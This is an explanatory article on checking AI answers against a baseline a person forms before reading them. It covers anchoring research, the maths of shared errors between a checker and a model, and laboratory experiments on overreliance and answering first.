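# Checking an AI answer against an independent baseline formed before reading it

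## How a baseline is formed and compared with an AI answer

An independent baseline is an answer, an estimate or a list of weak points that a person settles on before seeing an AI answer and then uses to judge it. The AI systems are mostly language models ("models" for short), which learn from text and answer questions in words. Their answers tend to be fluent and confident whether or not they are correct. Most people check an answer by reading it and asking whether it looks right. A baseline lets them compare the answer with something they had already worked out and see where the two differ.

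The arrangement comes from older research on advice, in which psychologists ask people to write down an estimate, show them someone else's, and then ask for a final figure. Applied to AI, this answer-first order means that the person records an answer before the AI answer appears. Practical guides now recommend the same habit. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter of a guide to AI for researchers, advises writers to set down their own position before turning to AI, "so you have something to compare against", and peer reviewers to write a preliminary assessment of a manuscript first. The habit takes time, and the baseline may be wrong.

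### Why the order matters

Anchoring is the tendency to make a judgement closer to a number or answer one has already seen. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10 and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

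People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. A hurried baseline can mislead the person who formed it in the same way.

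It is now unclear whether too little adjustment explains anchoring in general. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues reasoned that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor, but they found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. Anchoring did not occur at all in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a forced choice between two options. Weber and Röseler (2025) nevertheless describe anchoring as very robust, though they say its mechanism remains unclear.

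Warnings seem to offer little protection. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated earlier experiments and found that warning people about anchoring did not change its effect. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another attempt that found evidence against any benefit from forewarning, at least for anchors that people generate themselves. Deciding to disregard the AI's figure is therefore a weak safeguard, and making an estimate before seeing that figure looks more promising. Yocco (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, recommends that software designers ask for the user's estimate before displaying the AI's. He adds that anchoring on a good answer helps. For example, a user who would have guessed $120 but settles on $140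 because the AI suggested a correct $150 ends up closer to the right figure. Anchoring is a problem when the AI is wrong and the person is supposed to catch the error.

Most AI answers contain much more than a number. Forming the baseline first also matters for these answers because finding an answer plausible is a weaker test than producing one. In *How Difficult Was It?*, Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles with a one-minute limit. For "chocolate", "truth" and "sorry", for instance, the Russian solution was the word for "bitter", which forms an expression with each. When participants failed and then saw a solution that clicked, they rated the puzzle as easier than unsolved puzzles whose solutions did not click. Every solution they saw was correct, so the experiment did not test whether people accept wrong ones. It does suggest how reading an answer can lead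 someone to underestimate the difficulty of the question, and so the room for error.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people accept wrong AI answers. High school graduates saw AI answers to problems they mostly could not solve, taken from a hard engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were right. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and no form of explanation raised this above about 60%. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones. Each group had 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

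People are also less likely to admit that they do not know something when they can consult AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake. The researchers had picked questions that their model nearly always got wrong, so these figures do not measure the harm in ordinary use.

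Readers miss omissions more often than other errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained an error. Readers noticed 69% of planted contradictions and 66% of planted inventions, but only 39% of omissions, and 16% reported an error where there was none. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an older experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some saw a diagram with three of its six main branches missing. Students who saw the full diagram put 8% of failures under "all other problems". Their estimates implied that one of the groups with missing branches should have put 47% there, but that group's figure was only double the 8%. Car mechanics with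 about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased in such a task, though they too failed to allow fully for the missing parts.

### Four kinds of baseline

The quickest baseline is a rough estimate with a range. The person breaks the quantity into a few factors, estimates each one, combines them, and notes the lowest and highest results that would not be surprising. This takes a few minutes and a rough sense of the magnitudes involved. It can expose a misplaced decimal point, monthly figures confused with yearly ones, or a large missing item, but it will miss any error smaller than its own imprecision. The range needs to be wider than feels natural. When people set bounds that they think have a 98% chance of containing the true value, that value should fall outside them 2%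 of the time. Tversky and Kahneman report that it does so about 30% of the time in most studies, and Slovic and colleagues report 20 to 50%.

A person who can do the whole task may prefer to work through it by their own method. This kind of baseline takes the most effort, since it uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save, and people in the position of Palod's participants cannot produce it. But it yields intermediate results as well as a final one, so a comparison can expose a false premise or a faulty step even when the two conclusions agree. A partial version is often practical, such as the outline of an argument or the one calculation on which a report depends. For writing, MIDAS similarly suggests making a rough draft of the key sections before using any AI text.

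Before reading the AI answer, a person can write a list of weak points, which are the parts of any answer to the question that are most likely to be wrong or missing. The list doesn't include an answer of its own. For a summary of research, the weak points might be the citations that support the main claim; for a contract, the termination clause. Writing the list takes minutes and requires knowing how such tasks usually go wrong, which many people know even if they can't do the task themselves. The list is especially useful for finding omissions, because an item on it prompts the person to look for something that the text does not contain. However, it doesn't establish whether the answer is right, since a listed part may turn out to be sound and errors the person didn't think of get no extra scrutiny.

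The fourth kind of baseline comes from putting the original question to another model, or to a new session of the same one, without showing it the first answer. This takes little effort and no expertise, and it can expose slips and inventions that appear in only one answer. It cannot expose errors that both models make, and models do share errors. A mistake in the question itself, such as a wrong date, will also affect both answers. The first answer is withheld because plausible text can mislead models too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models acting as judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. Even when two fresh answers match, MIDAS describes the match as giving only "modest additional confidence" and still tells the reader to check the original source.

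### Comparing the two answers

Once a baseline exists, the comparison has five steps.

1. Record the baseline in writing, with its range and the assumptions behind it. A figure kept only in the head can drift once another is on the screen.
2. Fix the tolerated gap, the largest difference that will pass without investigation. Some professions set one by rule. A person who chooses it after reading can always find that the gap in front of them is small enough.
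3. Read the AI answer.
4. Locate the difference. Break both answers into the same parts and compare them part by part, until one or two parts account for the gap.
5. Settle the matter with outside evidence, such as a price list, a source document or a measurement. The baseline can show where to look, but it is no proof that the AI answer is wrong.

Suppose someone needs a budget for printing and posting leaflets to 40,000 households. Before asking a model, they guess 15p a leaflet for printing and 40p for postage, so their estimate is 40,000 × (£0.15 + £0.40) = £22,000. They note that postage and the number of households are the weak points in this estimate, and decide to look into any gap larger than a quarter of it, or £5,500. The model then gives a budget of £6,400. The gap is £15,600, nearly three times the limit.

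The budget of £6,400 for 40,000 leaflets works out at 16p each, close to the reader's figure for printing alone. It covers paper, printing and folding, but not postage. At the reader's price, postage comes to £16,000, which explains all of the gap except £400, the difference between the two printing figures. Someone who read the budget without a baseline might well have accepted it, since every line is reasonable and the sum is correct.

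The reader still does not know the true cost. Suppose a printer confirms 16p and a delivery firm quotes 30p, which brings the job to £18,400. The reader's price for postage was a third too high, but the baseline was good enough to reveal that the AI budget had left out postage, the largest item. If the reader had forgotten postage too, the two totals would have been £6,000 and £6,400, and nothing would have prompted a check. This is false agreement, in which both answerers accept the same wrong answer and comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

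### Overreliance, underreliance and weight of advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure overreliance and underreliance, defines overreliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong and underreliance as rejecting AI advice that is right. Adopting the £6,400 budget would be overreliance. If the model had included postage and the reader had forgotten it, insisting on £6,000 would have been underreliance.

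The same group of people can both reject good advice and accept bad advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected more than a quarter of the good advice and accepted about three fifths of the bad. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often participants followed it but had little effect on their ability to tell good advice from bad. A fall in overreliance is therefore not enough to show that a checking procedure works, because people who simply reject more advice will also rely less on bad advice.

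Researchers need a person's first answer to measure properly how much that person relies on an AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) counts overreliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. It draws no conclusion when the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

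For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the person with the leaflets had split the difference, writing £14,200, instead of looking for the cause of the gap. The weight of advice would be (14,200 − 22,000) / (6,400 − 22,000) = −7,800 / −15,600 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice entirely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice, and undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

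People usually move their estimates less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Rosbach and colleagues found a stronger influence among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI's figure counted for nearly as much in the final estimates as the experts' own earlier ones.

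No single weight suits every case. Moving halfway makes sense when two independent estimates scatter around the true value, because their errors partly cancel, but it works poorly when one estimate leaves out an item. Here the halfway figure of £14,200 is £4,200 below the true cost, while the reader's original £22,000 was only £3,600 above it.

People also tend to anchor on their first estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives this as one explanation of why people make too little use of good advice. Another is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Comparing the two answers part by part should help with the second problem, since it puts both sets of reasons side by side, but the anchoring remains.

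## What agreement and disagreement can show in theory

If the reader and the model both leave postage out of a budget, comparing their budgets won't reveal the mistake. The value of a comparison therefore depends on how often both make the same mistake. Yes-or-no questions are the simplest case. Each has only one wrong answer, so the reader and the model always agree when both are wrong.

### How often both are wrong

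Suppose that an AI gets a share p1 = 10% of a large set of questions wrong, and that a checker, who may be a person or a second model, gets a share p2 = 20% wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the checker is also wrong on 20% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, so both are wrong on p1 × p2 = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all the questions.

Errors usually overlap more than this, and the error correlation, ρ, measures by how much. To calculate it, score each answerer 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correlation between the two sets of scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here the covariance is the share of questions on which both are wrong, minus p1·p2. The standard deviations are √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)). Rearranging gives a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply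 to false claims that two language models both accept:

P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The same algebra holds for any set of yes-or-no questions. In the example, the two square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, so each 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points to the share of questions that both get wrong. With ρ = 0.3, that share is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 5.6%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a slightly lower average correlation, 0.25, between models' answers.

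The AI and the checker can both be wrong at most as often as the more accurate one is wrong, which here is 10% of the time. This happens when the checker repeats every one of the AI's errors and adds some others. The correlation between their errors is then 0.67, the highest these error rates allow. Their errors may also not overlap at all, unless the two error rates add up to more than 100%. Knowing how accurate each one is therefore isn't enough to tell how often they fail together, which here could be anywhere from 0 to 10% of the time.

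Coverage is the share of the more accurate answerer's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − P(both wrong) / (the smaller of p1 and p2)

In the example the AI is the more accurate, so coverage is the share of the AI's errors that the comparison brings to light. It is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80% when the errors are unrelated and 1 − 0.056/0.10 = 44% when ρ is 0.3. For every 1,000 questions, the two cases look like this:

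| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 756 |
| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 44 |
| Only the checker wrong | 180 | 144 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 56 |
| Coverage of the AI's errors | 80% | 44% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 97% | 93% |
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 69% | 77% |

The AI's and the checker's errors can have a correlation of 0.3 without any contact between the two. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a model in which every answerer gets some questions wrong and errors on the rest are independent. With the error rates used here, the correlation is 0.3 if both get one question in 21 wrong for this reason and, on the other 20, the AI errs 5.5% of the time and the checker 16%, independently. A few trick questions or popular misconceptions could produce this pattern. For two answerers, ρ and their error rates determine how often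 both fail, but Chen proves that this is no longer true for three or more.

### What an agreed answer is worth

If their errors are unrelated, the AI and the checker agree on 740 of 1,000 questions, and 720 of those answers (97%) are right. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, they agree on 812 questions, but only 93% of the agreed answers are right. The AI alone is right 90% of the time, so the correlation removes more than half of the accuracy that agreement would otherwise add. A checker who nearly always agrees with the AI may be making the same mistakes.

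Philosophers have studied the same problem in the form of two witnesses who tell the same story. According to Michael Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, the second witness adds evidence only if, given what the first has said, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. In the example with unrelated errors, the checker agrees with 80% of the AI's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is right by four, from 9:1 to 36:1. With ρ = 0.3, the checker agrees with 84% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to 13.5:1.

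The ratio can fall below one. When ρ exceeds about 0.56, the checker agrees with a larger share of the AI's wrong answers than of its right ones, so an agreed answer is slightly less reliable than an unchecked AI answer. This would require a checker who makes nearly all the mistakes the AI makes and many others too.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a useful check either. Someone who answers by tossing a coin is wrong on half of all questions, independently of the AI. They therefore contradict half of the AI's errors, compared with 44% for the correlated checker. But they also contradict half of the AI's right answers, and when they agree with the AI, its answer is right 90% of the time, the same as before the toss. Agreement with a baseline is evidence only if the baseline reflects some knowledge of the subject. The philosopher Erik Olsson proved a related result about witnesses, which the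 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out. If neither of two independent reports makes a claim more probable by itself, the two together don't either.

### What a disagreement means

When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show whether they are right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, builds a method on this asymmetry that uses only counts of the answers given and requires no knowledge of the subject. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of AI answers and called each pair a win for the first, a win for the second or a tie. One grader declared ten ties and the other three. He shows from the graders' totals alone that no possible answer key would make both of them right more than 46% of the time in all three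 categories. The method cannot identify which grader is at fault. It also assumes that each question has a correct answer, but graders may disagree because a question is ambiguous.

Error rates show who is more likely to be wrong when the AI and the checker disagree. With unrelated errors, they disagree on 260 questions in 1,000, and the AI is right on 180 of them, or 69%. With ρ = 0.3, they disagree on 188, and the AI is right on 144, or 77%. Whatever the correlation, the more accurate answerer is right in most disagreements, because excluding shared errors removes the same number from each side and leaves the less accurate one with more errors of its own. As AI improves, the checker becomes more likely to be the one who is wrong in a disagreement. If the AI erred on only 2% of questions and the checker still erred independently on 20%, the AI would be right in 92% of disagreements.

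People who keep their own answer whenever they disagree with the AI therefore end up with their own error rate of 20%, and would have done better to accept every AI answer. If they always defer to the AI, they get its error rate of 10%, which they would have had without forming a baseline. The comparison helps only if a disagreement leads them to look for further evidence. If that evidence always identifies the correct answer, the only errors left are those the person and the AI share. These affect 2% of questions if the two sets of errors are unrelated and 5.6% if ρ = 0.3.

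Investigating disagreements takes work, and the AI is right in most of them. With unrelated errors, the person investigates 260 questions to find 80 AI errors, and with ρ = 0.3 they investigate 188 to find 44. If the investigation reaches the right answer less than 69% of the time in the first case, or less than 77% in the second, the person would do better to accept the AI answer on every disputed question.

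A checker who knows less but errs independently of the AI can be more useful than a better-informed one whose errors overlap with the AI's. Suppose the AI errs on 10% of questions. If a checker errs on 30%, with no correlation, disagreement flags 70% of the AI's errors, and agreed answers are right 95% of the time. If the checker instead errs on 20%, with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, disagreement flags 44% of the AI's errors, and agreed answers are right 93% of the time. However, the first checker's disagreements lead to 340 investigations per 1,000 questions, compared with 188 for the second. Which checker is better depends on how many resources an investigation takes and how much harm a missed error does.

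### Questions with many possible answers

Most questions people ask an AI have more than two possible answers, so two answers can both be wrong and still differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often two models fail together separately from how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. Only identical wrong answers produce false agreement, because comparing different wrong answers still reveals a problem.

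If each question in the example with unrelated errors has four options, and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, both answerers are still wrong on 20 questions in 1,000 but choose the same wrong option on only about seven. An agreed answer is then right 99% of the time, up from 97%. If the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, and every wrong number is equally likely, the two almost never give the same wrong answer. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument about witnesses in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. False witnesses have so many stories to choose from that two who have not spoken to each other are very unlikely to invent the same one.

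Lewis assumed that all the false stories were equally likely, but wrong answers seldom are. People who leave postage out of a budget arrive at similar totals, like the £6,000 and £6,400 in the leaflet example. Language models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both missed a question in one large collection of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With that figure and ρ = 0.3, agreed answers in the example would be right 96% of the time. More wrong answers also count as agreement when the tolerated gap is wider, and the reader with the leaflets would have let any budget from £16,500 to £27,500 pass.

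*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some evidence that agreement is more informative when there are more possible answers. Ding analysed sets of 50 answers that a single model gave to the same question, and tested whether closer agreement among them went with a correct majority answer. On four-option science questions, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 across six combinations of model and prompt. On mathematics problems with answers from 0 to 999, it was higher for every combination, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59. However, the two tests also differ in subject, and a model's agreement with itself is less informative than agreement between two answerers.

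Removing the options also makes questions harder. Chen put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to a pool of models with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered each question correctly with the options, but every model failed on ten of them without the options. The models needn't have given the same wrong answers, so many of these failures might still have shown up as disagreements. A disagreement on an open question may therefore be between two wrong answers. In the example with ρ = 0.3 and the 60% figure, both answers are wrong in about a tenth of disagreements, so an investigation that only chooses between the two will sometimes have no correct answer to choose.

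### Why reading the AI answer first raises the correlation

A checker who has already read the AI answer may adopt its errors. Huemer gives the extreme case of a second witness who asks the first what he is going to say and then repeats it. The second witness would agree whether or not the story was true, so his agreement is no evidence for it. Anchoring on the AI answer weakens the evidence from a checker's agreement in the same way, but doesn't eliminate it.

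Suppose the checker reads the AI answers first, adopts half of them without further thought, and works out the rest independently. The checker's error rate falls from 20% to 15% because the AI is more accurate. But the AI and the checker are now both wrong on 6% of questions instead of 2%. The error correlation rises from 0 to 0.42, and coverage, the share of the AI's errors that the checker exposes, drops from 80% to 40%.

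A similar paradox arises in voting theory. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong and form their views independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) adds an opinion leader whom the voters listen to. The leader can make the voters' beliefs correlated, and the theorem can then fail precisely because the leader is reliable.

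In theory, answering before reading the AI's answer keeps its errors from influencing the person's own. The comparison should therefore use the answer the person wrote down beforehand, since one revised after reading may include the AI's errors. Even with this order, the person and the model can make the same mistake if they both rely on the same incorrect web page or misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

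### Averaging two estimates

With numerical estimates a person can also combine the two figures, and here too the benefit depends on how far the errors differ. If two unbiased estimates have the same typical error (standard deviation) σ, and r is the correlation between the sizes of their errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, then

typical error of the average = σ·√((1 + r)/2)

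If the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated (r = 0), the average has 71% of the error of either estimate. With r = 0.5 it has 87%, and with r = 1 averaging doesn't reduce the error. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that both estimates share. For example, if estimates of £6,000 and £6,400 both leave out postage, their average of £6,200 leaves it out too.

A plain average also works badly when one estimate is much better than the other. If the errors are independent but one is typically twice as large, the average's typical error is about 12% larger than the better estimate's. Giving the better estimate more weight solves this if the person knows which one it is.

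### Asking for a claim and its opposite

Calculating coverage requires a set of questions with known answers, which people checking an AI answer rarely have. Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that can prove that some shared errors exist without an answer key. The checker puts a claim and its opposite to both answerers, as separate questions, and counts the pairs in which both answerers accept both claims.

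One of their pairs consists of the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. Exactly one of these is true, so an answerer who accepts both has accepted a false claim. If two answerers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and this shared error can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

In their worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The check therefore proves that the false agreement rate is at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so these are percentages of false claims. They are not comparable with the 2% and 5.6% in the earlier example, which are percentages of all questions.

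The check misses the other four pairs because in each of them at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is wrong but consistent. When both models do this, their verdicts look the same as those of two models that are both right. When one model does this and the other accepts both claims, the second has contradicted itself, but nothing shows whether the claim they both accept is the false one.

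The check can't establish that shared errors are rare. If two models accept a claim and reject its opposite, their answers are consistent with either one being true, so their agreement could be correct or mistaken. Their answers alone therefore can't rule out that every claim they both accept is false. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no limit below 100% can be placed on the share of these claims that are false without either known answers or some assumption about which claims are true.

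The share of false agreements the check finds also depends on how the models answer. A model inclined to answer yes will accept many claims along with their opposites, which makes its errors easy to catch. On four sets of claims, the check found between 71% and 98% of the false agreements in models' ordinary yes-or-no answers. After the researchers raised the threshold for counting an answer as a yes, it found between 30% and 78%. A model trained to treat opposites consistently could pass the check with a count near zero and still share many errors with its partner.

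The two claims must be exact opposites. "The company was founded in Leeds" and "The company was founded in London" may both be false, and if two claims are both true, correct answers will look like shared errors. The check also suits two models in separate sessions better than a person and a model, because someone who has just judged a claim will usually recognise its opposite and answer consistently, whether or not the first judgement was right.

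## Laboratory experiments on answering before seeing the advice

The examples above assume that checkers work out their own answers, which people often don't do when a device can give them one instantly. Psychologists saw this with calculators before they studied it with AI. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports an experiment in which 240 students were given six arithmetic problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the students, the calculator inflated the answers to two problems by 15%. A student who typed in 1994 − 1942, for example, saw 60 instead of 52.

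The researchers counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or overrode the calculator with the right answer. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for this subtraction did either. On the other problem, 6,766 ÷ 12, the calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83, and 8 of 109 users were suspicious. When the researchers asked for feedback at the end, 4 of the 120 students who had seen wrong answers mentioned doubts about the calculator.

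The calculator made some students wait four seconds for each result. The researchers hoped these students would use the time to make a rough mental estimate, but the delay had no detectable effect on suspicion. Nobody had told the students to estimate, so the experiment shows only that a pause isn't enough to make people form a baseline. A rough estimate might not have helped much with errors this small. Someone who rounded the subtraction to 1990 − 1940 would expect about 50, and might well accept 60.

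Two later studies used much larger errors. In pilot tests, the researchers inflated answers by 30%, 60%, 90% and 120%, and only the largest error raised suspicion substantially. In the second study, with 120 students, the calculator therefore showed 114 instead of 52, and 53 of 87 users were suspicious. On the division problem, only 16 of 110 were. Students noticed errors more often when the problems described real situations, such as a grandmother's age, than when they contained only numbers. A comparison across the studies suggests that this wording accounted for most of the increase in suspicion. Students could tell without calculating that 114 is an unlikely age, so general knowledge gave them a baseline.

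The researchers also added answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. When the calculator gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, 42 of 72 users were suspicious, compared with 26 of 99 when it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. In the third study, 122 students could win a gift card for good results. They scored higher on the accompanying mathematics tests than earlier students had, but were no more suspicious of the calculator. In all three studies, students with better numerical skills were more likely to notice a problem.

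### When AI advice is simply available

Experiments with chatbots show a similar pattern. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

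People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half of the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people with access to it got roughly 51% right overall, slightly more than those without. But access affected people's awareness of their own errors. Those with access had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

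A second study limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy on a problem without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Among people under the limit who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

In a third study, with 450 people, some received money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without these incentives. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad and not just more sceptical, though they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

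People can be influenced by advice they didn't ask for. In the last of the film-detail experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, an AI answer that was nearly always wrong appeared automatically for half of the 853 participants. With no money at stake, participants who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 7% right, while those without AI declined 35% and got 27% right. The people who saw the AI answer attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given.

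Financial incentives helped a little here too. When people earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, those who saw the AI's advice declined to answer 7% of the questions and got 14% right. Those without AI declined 39% and still got 27% right. In an earlier experiment, where people had to request the advice, the same payments reduced requests from 5.3 to 4.5 out of a possible six.

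None of these experiments required participants to answer first, so they show what people do when they are free to form a baseline but nothing prompts them to.

### Requiring a first answer

In this context, later researchers most often cite the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with something similar. When the AI was wrong, people who had already given their own answer did better than people who saw the AI's answer from the start. They also accepted its advice less often, though they didn't avoid all of its errors.

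Buçinca and her colleagues call such a requirement a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think a problem through before they can accept an answer. Their paper combines the results of several designs, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, raise this problem about another of the designs, which showed people an explanation only if they asked for it.

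Agudo and colleagues measured both the first answer and the final one. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw verdicts from what they believed was an AI system, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's verdict and confirmed or changed it. The other group saw the AI's verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement.

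In the third case, where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the verdict, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. This advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the verdict too. Their accuracy fell to 43%, compared with 34% for the other group at the same stage, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 finished with the right answer and 10 with the AI's, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Many of them had apparently started with the right answer and made it worse by compromising with the AI's.

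The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three cases, and participants rated guilt from 0 to 100. Where the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong verdict gave an average rating of 18, and those who had seen it gave 28. Where the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. After seeing the wrong verdicts, 31% of the group that judged first got all three cases right, compared with 30% of the other group.

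In both experiments, answering first improved the answers people gave before seeing the advice but made no clear difference to the answers they gave with it. This is a poor result if only the final answer matters, but it is more encouraging for someone who uses the first answer to decide what to investigate. The participants had no way to investigate, since they could only reread the same statements or defer to the advice. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should judge first, the AI should provide a second opinion, and a third party should examine any disagreement.

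Answering first does sometimes improve final answers. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who made an estimate, saw an algorithm's assessment and then estimated again were more accurate than both those who saw the assessment first and those who never saw it.

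### When the first answer repeats the AI's mistake

The errors in the courtroom experiments were planted in cases that most people could judge correctly. Kokje and colleagues instead used a real face-recognition program, which made its own errors. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the program was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the experiment that required a first answer, each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the program's answer next to the photographs, and 40 by deciding first. In the last condition they saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their minds. For every 1,000 pairs, the published percentages give these errors:

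| Error | Program's answer shown at once | Person decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejects a right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Person accepts a wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Person makes the same mistake as the program, so no contradiction appears | not measured separately | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Participants did better with either kind of advice than with none, and the difference in total errors between the two kinds was not statistically significant. Deciding first led to fewer errors on pairs that the program got right, but more on pairs that it got wrong (28 per 1,000, compared with 21). Most of those 28 were cases of false agreement.

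The results also give a rare measurement of the quantities in the previous section. The program was wrong on 75 pairs in 1,000, and people's first answers contradicted it on 56 of those, so coverage was 74%. The first answers were wrong on about 12% of all pairs, which implies an error correlation of about 0.12. Comparing the answers missed a quarter of the program's errors, even though people and the program mostly made mistakes on different pairs.

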